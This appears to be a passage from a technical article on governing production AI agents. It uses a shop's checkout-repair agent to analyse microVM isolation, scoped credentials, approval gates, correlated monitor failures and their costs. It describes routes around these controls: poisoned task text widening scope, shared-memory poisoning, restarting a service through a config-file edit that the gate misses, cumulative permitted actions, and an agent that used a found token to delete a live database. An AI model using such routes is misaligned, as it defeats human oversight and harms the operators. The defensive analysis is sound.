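| 1. Start the microVM | The harness opens task `repair-311` and starts a clean microVM with a short list of allowed addresses | Harness | No agent starts, and an engineer does the repair by hand |
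| 2. Issue read access | The credential proxy gets tokens for reading the checkout logs and orders | Authorization server | The agent can't read anything in production |
| 3. Diagnose | The agent searches the logs and finds that order 58213 has no currency | Egress control and proxy, for each request | The requests fail, and the agent reports that it lacks evidence |
| 4. Request the restart | The agent asks for a restart to follow the correction, and the gate holds the request | Approval gate | Nothing runs |
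| 5. Request and approve the record change | The gate shows the change to engineer 4, who accepts it at 11:40 | Engineer 4 | The request goes to another approver or expires |
| 6. Execute | The database corrects the order at 11:40:02. Engineer 4 then accepts the restart, which runs at 12:01 | Gate and proxy, then the database or service manager | The write doesn't run. If only the reply is lost, the gate checks the result before anyone tries again |
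| 7. Verify | The monitoring service confirms that checkout loads the order | Monitoring service | The agent gets no more writes, and an engineer checks by hand |
| 8. Revoke | The authorization server cancels the task's tokens, and the proxy stops accepting its handles | Authorization server and proxy | Either one can block further requests made through the proxy, and the restart token expires within five minutes anyway |
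| 9. Destroy | The harness destroys the microVM, and the audit log remains | Harness | The leftover machine has no usable credentials, and the next comparison of machines with tasks finds it |

No unapproved write runs, no matter which component breaks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) generalizes this into a rule that an action goes ahead only if every applicable control has confirmed it.

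Some products have the opposite default. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that decides which tool calls an agent may make. If the service doesn't respond, the calling program can either block the call (fail closed) or run it and record that it was unchecked (fail open). The documentation recommends failing closed wherever the policy has to block calls, but the default is to fail open. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) reports the same default in the system it tested.

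Azure SRE Agent's network settings need a similar check because they allow unrestricted access by default. Microsoft recommends that setting only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. A customer who has read about the default-deny rule that Microsoft's engineers describe might assume it is already on.

Failing closed can also keep the shop's checkout down while somebody repairs the gate. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, reduces this problem with a few emergency actions that people authorise in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe position. The shop could let its agent put up a maintenance page and call an engineer. These actions shouldn't include restarts or database changes, because then breaking the gate would be a way to avoid approval.

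Step 6 depends most on current information. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that refuses a change if it can't check for revoked permissions or read the target's current state. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after being granted. Their system held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for one that had already run. They compared it with a system that never rechecked approvals, so the test doesn't show that it is better than other designs that recheck them.

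### Removing one control at a time

The table shows what could go wrong in the checkout repair if the shop left out one control. It covers the two parts of isolation separately.

| Control removed | Harm that becomes possible | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM | A script reads the harness's files, takes a credential or changes the gate's settings | Little, if the harness, proxy and gate run on the same machine |
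| Egress control | A script sends order data to an unknown website | Nothing, once the agent has read the data |
| Task-scoped credential | The agent restarts payments or deletes the orders table | The approver |
| Approval gate | The agent enters the wrong currency, or restarts checkout too early | Nothing, because both writes are within scope |

Removing the microVM can also disable task-scoped credentials and human approval, because they work only if the agent can't reach the programs that enforce them. The microVM also reduces the number of approvals, since without a sandbox an approver would have to judge local commands as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code as products that automatically allow actions inside the sandbox and require approval only for actions that would cross its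 boundary.

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) tested software that checks agents' tool calls. With every check in place, the software blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Liu then made 16 copies, each with one check missing. Six attacks succeeded against the copy that didn't check whether a call matched a permission the caller held.

When approval was removed, none of the 18 attacks clearly succeeded, though three results were inconclusive. Approval still mattered, because a separate test confirmed that a write within the caller's permissions could then run unapproved. A control can therefore seem useless when other controls stop the same test cases. Noyan found this with the ban on risky combinations of permissions, which had an effect only without the classifier. The shop should test each control on a copy of the system with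 the others switched off.

Liu also tested a weaker arrangement that had approval prompts but didn't check permissions for each call. When the simulated approver accepted everything, 11 of the 18 attacks succeeded. When the approver refused everything, three still succeeded, and only 14 of the 25 legitimate workflows finished. Refusals couldn't stop attacks that disclosed information without triggering a prompt.

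### A calculation with invented inputs

Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful writes over some period, and its task scopes stop 80 of them. Both numbers are invented. The catch rates come from Anthropic's test, in which people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated reviewer blocked 89%. If the controls fail independently, the number of harmful writes that run is:

*harmful writes that run = N × (1 − s) × (1 − c)*

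Here *N* is the number proposed, *s* is the share that scope stops, and *c* is the share of the rest that the approver or reviewer catches.

| | Writes that reach review | Run after a person's review | Run after automated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| With task scopes | 20 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| Without task scopes | 100 | 86.4 | 11.0 |

With an approver this careless, the two controls together stop about 83 harmful writes, and task-scoped credentials account for 80 of them. A better reviewer also makes a large difference, but even the automated one lets through five times as many harmful writes without scoped credentials as with them.

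The formula leaves out isolation because it assumes that every write goes through both controls. Suppose five of the 100 writes take a route around them, perhaps with a key the agent found in a file. Those five would all run, raising the total with automated review from about 2 to about 7. Closing that route would prevent more harm than perfecting the reviewer.

### Why the failures are not independent

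The calculation uses the same catch rate with and without scope. But scope removes the writes that obviously don't belong to the task, and the harmful ones that remain are harder to recognise. An approver would probably notice a request to delete the customer table during a currency repair. A request to set the wrong currency on one of the orders being repaired is within scope and looks like what the engineer asked for.

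Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful writes are obviously wrong and the other 20 look like ordinary repairs. A reviewer that catches 98% of the obvious ones and 53% of the others has an overall catch rate of 89%. If scope stops the 80 obvious writes, the reviewer sees only the difficult 20, and about nine of them run instead of two. The correct formula multiplies the share that scope misses by the reviewer's miss rate on those particular writes:

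*P(both miss) = P(scope misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that scope missed)*

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same actions. It compared a set of rules that look for patterns in an action's text with language models acting as reviewers. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
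|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Written rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

*n = ln(share that all miss) / ln(g)*

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two models together were worth ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 checks, so the second model added much less protection than its own accuracy suggests. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says that layers that fail for the same reasons "give little more than one". The rules and the model together were worth about two checks.

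This is somewhat encouraging for combining a fixed scope with an automated reviewer. However, Yang's rules weren't based on the agent's task, whereas a task scope allows the writes that look appropriate for the task. The rules also weren't designed for cloud systems, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about them. Yang had no data on human approvers, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

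Kim et al. (2026) warn in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that adding one defence may inadvertently undermine another. In the shop, engineer 4 might read requests less carefully because the credentials are narrow. The person who writes the scopes might also leave them slightly too broad because engineer 4 will review the changes.

### One weakness behind several controls

If a single administrator account can change the egress rules, issue credentials and approve writes, anyone who gets into it can defeat all three controls. Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent's security layers operate independently, so a compromise in one doesn't spread to the others. That may be true of the software, but it doesn't help if the customer gives one person control of every layer. The shop should put isolation, credentials and approval under different accounts, and require a second person for any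 change to the controls' settings.

One of Microsoft's sample policies requires two approvals for deletions and production writes, with a 30-minute limit. The policy protects the shop only if two different people give the approvals. An administrator who can create accounts or reset passwords might be able to give both.

A poisoned task description can also affect both the credential scope and the human approval. If a customer's delivery note has led the classifier to add the customer table to the scope, the approver may see the same note when the agent asks to change that table. The request then seems to be in order because the approver is checking it against the same poisoned text that widened the scope.

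The remedy is to give the controls different evidence. The credential's scope could come from the engineer's own words, and the approval screen could show data from the invoicing service. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that checkers relying on the same source can fail together, and recommended counting independent sources instead of votes.

Shared memory can spread a problem from one task to the next. Microsoft's engineers point out that a user with few permissions could teach a shared agent something that influences a more privileged user's later session. For example, if the agent learned that checkout faults always require a restart of the payments service, it might request one while working for an engineer who is allowed to approve it. A new microVM wouldn't help, because the memory is stored outside it. The shop should therefore treat changes to shared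 memory as writes.

Finally, the agent may have a second tool that produces the same effect. The gate might hold every call to `restart_service` but allow edits to a configuration file, even though checkout restarts whenever that file changes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found such a gap in Claude Code's auto mode, whose reviewer didn't check some changes the agent made by editing files. To close the gap, the approval rule has to cover the effect, whichever tool produces it. In the shop, the service manager could refuse any restart without an approval.

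### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Even if every control works, an agent can cause harm through a series of permitted actions. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, an agent asks to send `report.csv` to an auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows when the user allowed only summary totals.

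Their monitor looks at how the steps connect:

1. A trusted recorder saves what each tool call actually did, without relying on the agent's description.
2. When the agent creates a file, the monitor labels it with the origins of everything the agent used to make it. So `report.csv` carries the label "raw invoice rows", even if the agent renames or copies it.
3. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the combined result with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".
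4. The gate blocks violations and unknowns.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 24 harmful tasks, each paired with a similar harmless one. Two small models did every task five times with the gate and five times without it, for 960 runs.

| Model | Harmful runs in which the harm occurred, without the gate | With the gate | Harmless runs finished, without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
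| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. When some records were missing, the gate blocked so many unknown cases that only 76.7% of harmless runs finished. The tasks were scripted, so the results don't show how often agents cause such harm in real use.

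People also had difficulty when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In these cases, volunteers who saw the prompt explaining the combined effect approved seven of 30 harmful requests, the same number as those who saw a plain log of the same facts.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent may be allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. If nothing tracks the daily total, the agent can make three $90 purchases in one day, each within the first limit, and exceed the second.

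Kurady and colleagues also describe an insurance application that must go to a manager if past losses exceed $250,000. The system checks the total when it is $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000. Each step is correct by itself, but nothing checks the final total of $285,000. The shop's gate could fail in the same way if it allowed a correction because an order was small and another step then added items to that order. Kurady and colleagues would recalculate the total from the original records just before the commitment.

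A gate's decision can also depend on earlier actions. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block an outside connection after an agent has read sensitive data, even though it would allow either action alone. Such rules may also block useful work. Liu added one to a system that checked calls individually. The rule stopped a transfer of personal data that the original checks had allowed, but it also blocked an unrelated meeting summary because the agent had read a calendar earlier.

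Short tasks reduce this problem. If each repair has its own microVM and narrow credentials, there are fewer earlier actions to combine. The shop still needs limits that cover several tasks, such as a daily maximum for refunds.

### What the design costs

| Control | Delay | Engineering work | Tasks that may not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVM and egress control | A short start, plus the time to load tools | Maintain images and the list of allowed addresses | Those that need a site or package the shop hasn't allowed |
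| Task-scoped credentials | Milliseconds per request | Define permissions, run the proxy and test every service's checks | Those whose scope omits something, about a fifth in Noyan's test |
| Approval gate | Minutes or hours per write | Build the approval screens, keep approvers on call and audit the gate | Those where nobody answers or the approver wrongly refuses |

Automated permission checks add almost no delay. In Hagverdiyev's tests, a typical request took about two milliseconds, whether the token was broad or scoped. It took 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program checked the policy. In Liu's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 4.6 seconds to respond, while a tool call with all its checks took less than a thousandth of that.

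Waiting for people takes much longer. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a simple model of the average time per case, which reduces to:

*average time = L + q × W*

Here *L* is the automated time, *q* is the share of cases that go to a person, and *W* is the time a person takes to respond. If the shop's agent needs two minutes, 40% of its repairs need approval, and approval takes 30 minutes, the average repair takes 14 minutes. Halving the agent's time would save one minute, whereas halving the share that needs approval would save six. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Microsoft's account of Azure SRE Agent, Mehta (2026) accordingly wants to reserve human review for consequences that the system can't limit by itself.

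Strict permissions can leave tasks unfinished even when the model is behaving well. Liu gave GPT-6.1 Sol 24 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no planted instructions. It completed 19 without controls and 16 or 17 with them, depending on the version, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Liu's permissions copied details from a reference solution, so the controls sometimes refused a call because the agent had chosen a different title or time.

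The engineering work also continues after launch. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Scopes and approval screens also need upkeep. Whenever the shop adds a service, somebody has to define its permissions, decide which of its writes need approval and test that the service enforces both.

### When a simpler arrangement is enough

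An agent that only investigates faults doesn't need an approval gate, as long as its credentials are read-only and an egress control limits where it can send what it reads. An agent with a few fixed tools and no way to run code has less need for a microVM, because there is no generated code to confine, but its credentials and approvals matter as much as they do for an agent that can run code.

The shop could drop both approval and narrow scopes in a disposable test environment with invented data, but it should first confirm that nothing there can reach production. PocketOS's agent was working on a test copy when it found the token it used to delete the live database.

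A company with few faults may not need an agent that makes changes. Suppose the shop has three checkout repairs a month, and an agent with write access would save an engineer 20 minutes on each. That is an hour a month, probably less than the time it takes to maintain a credential proxy and an approval gate. The shop would do better to have the agent read the logs and draft the correction, and have an engineer run it.
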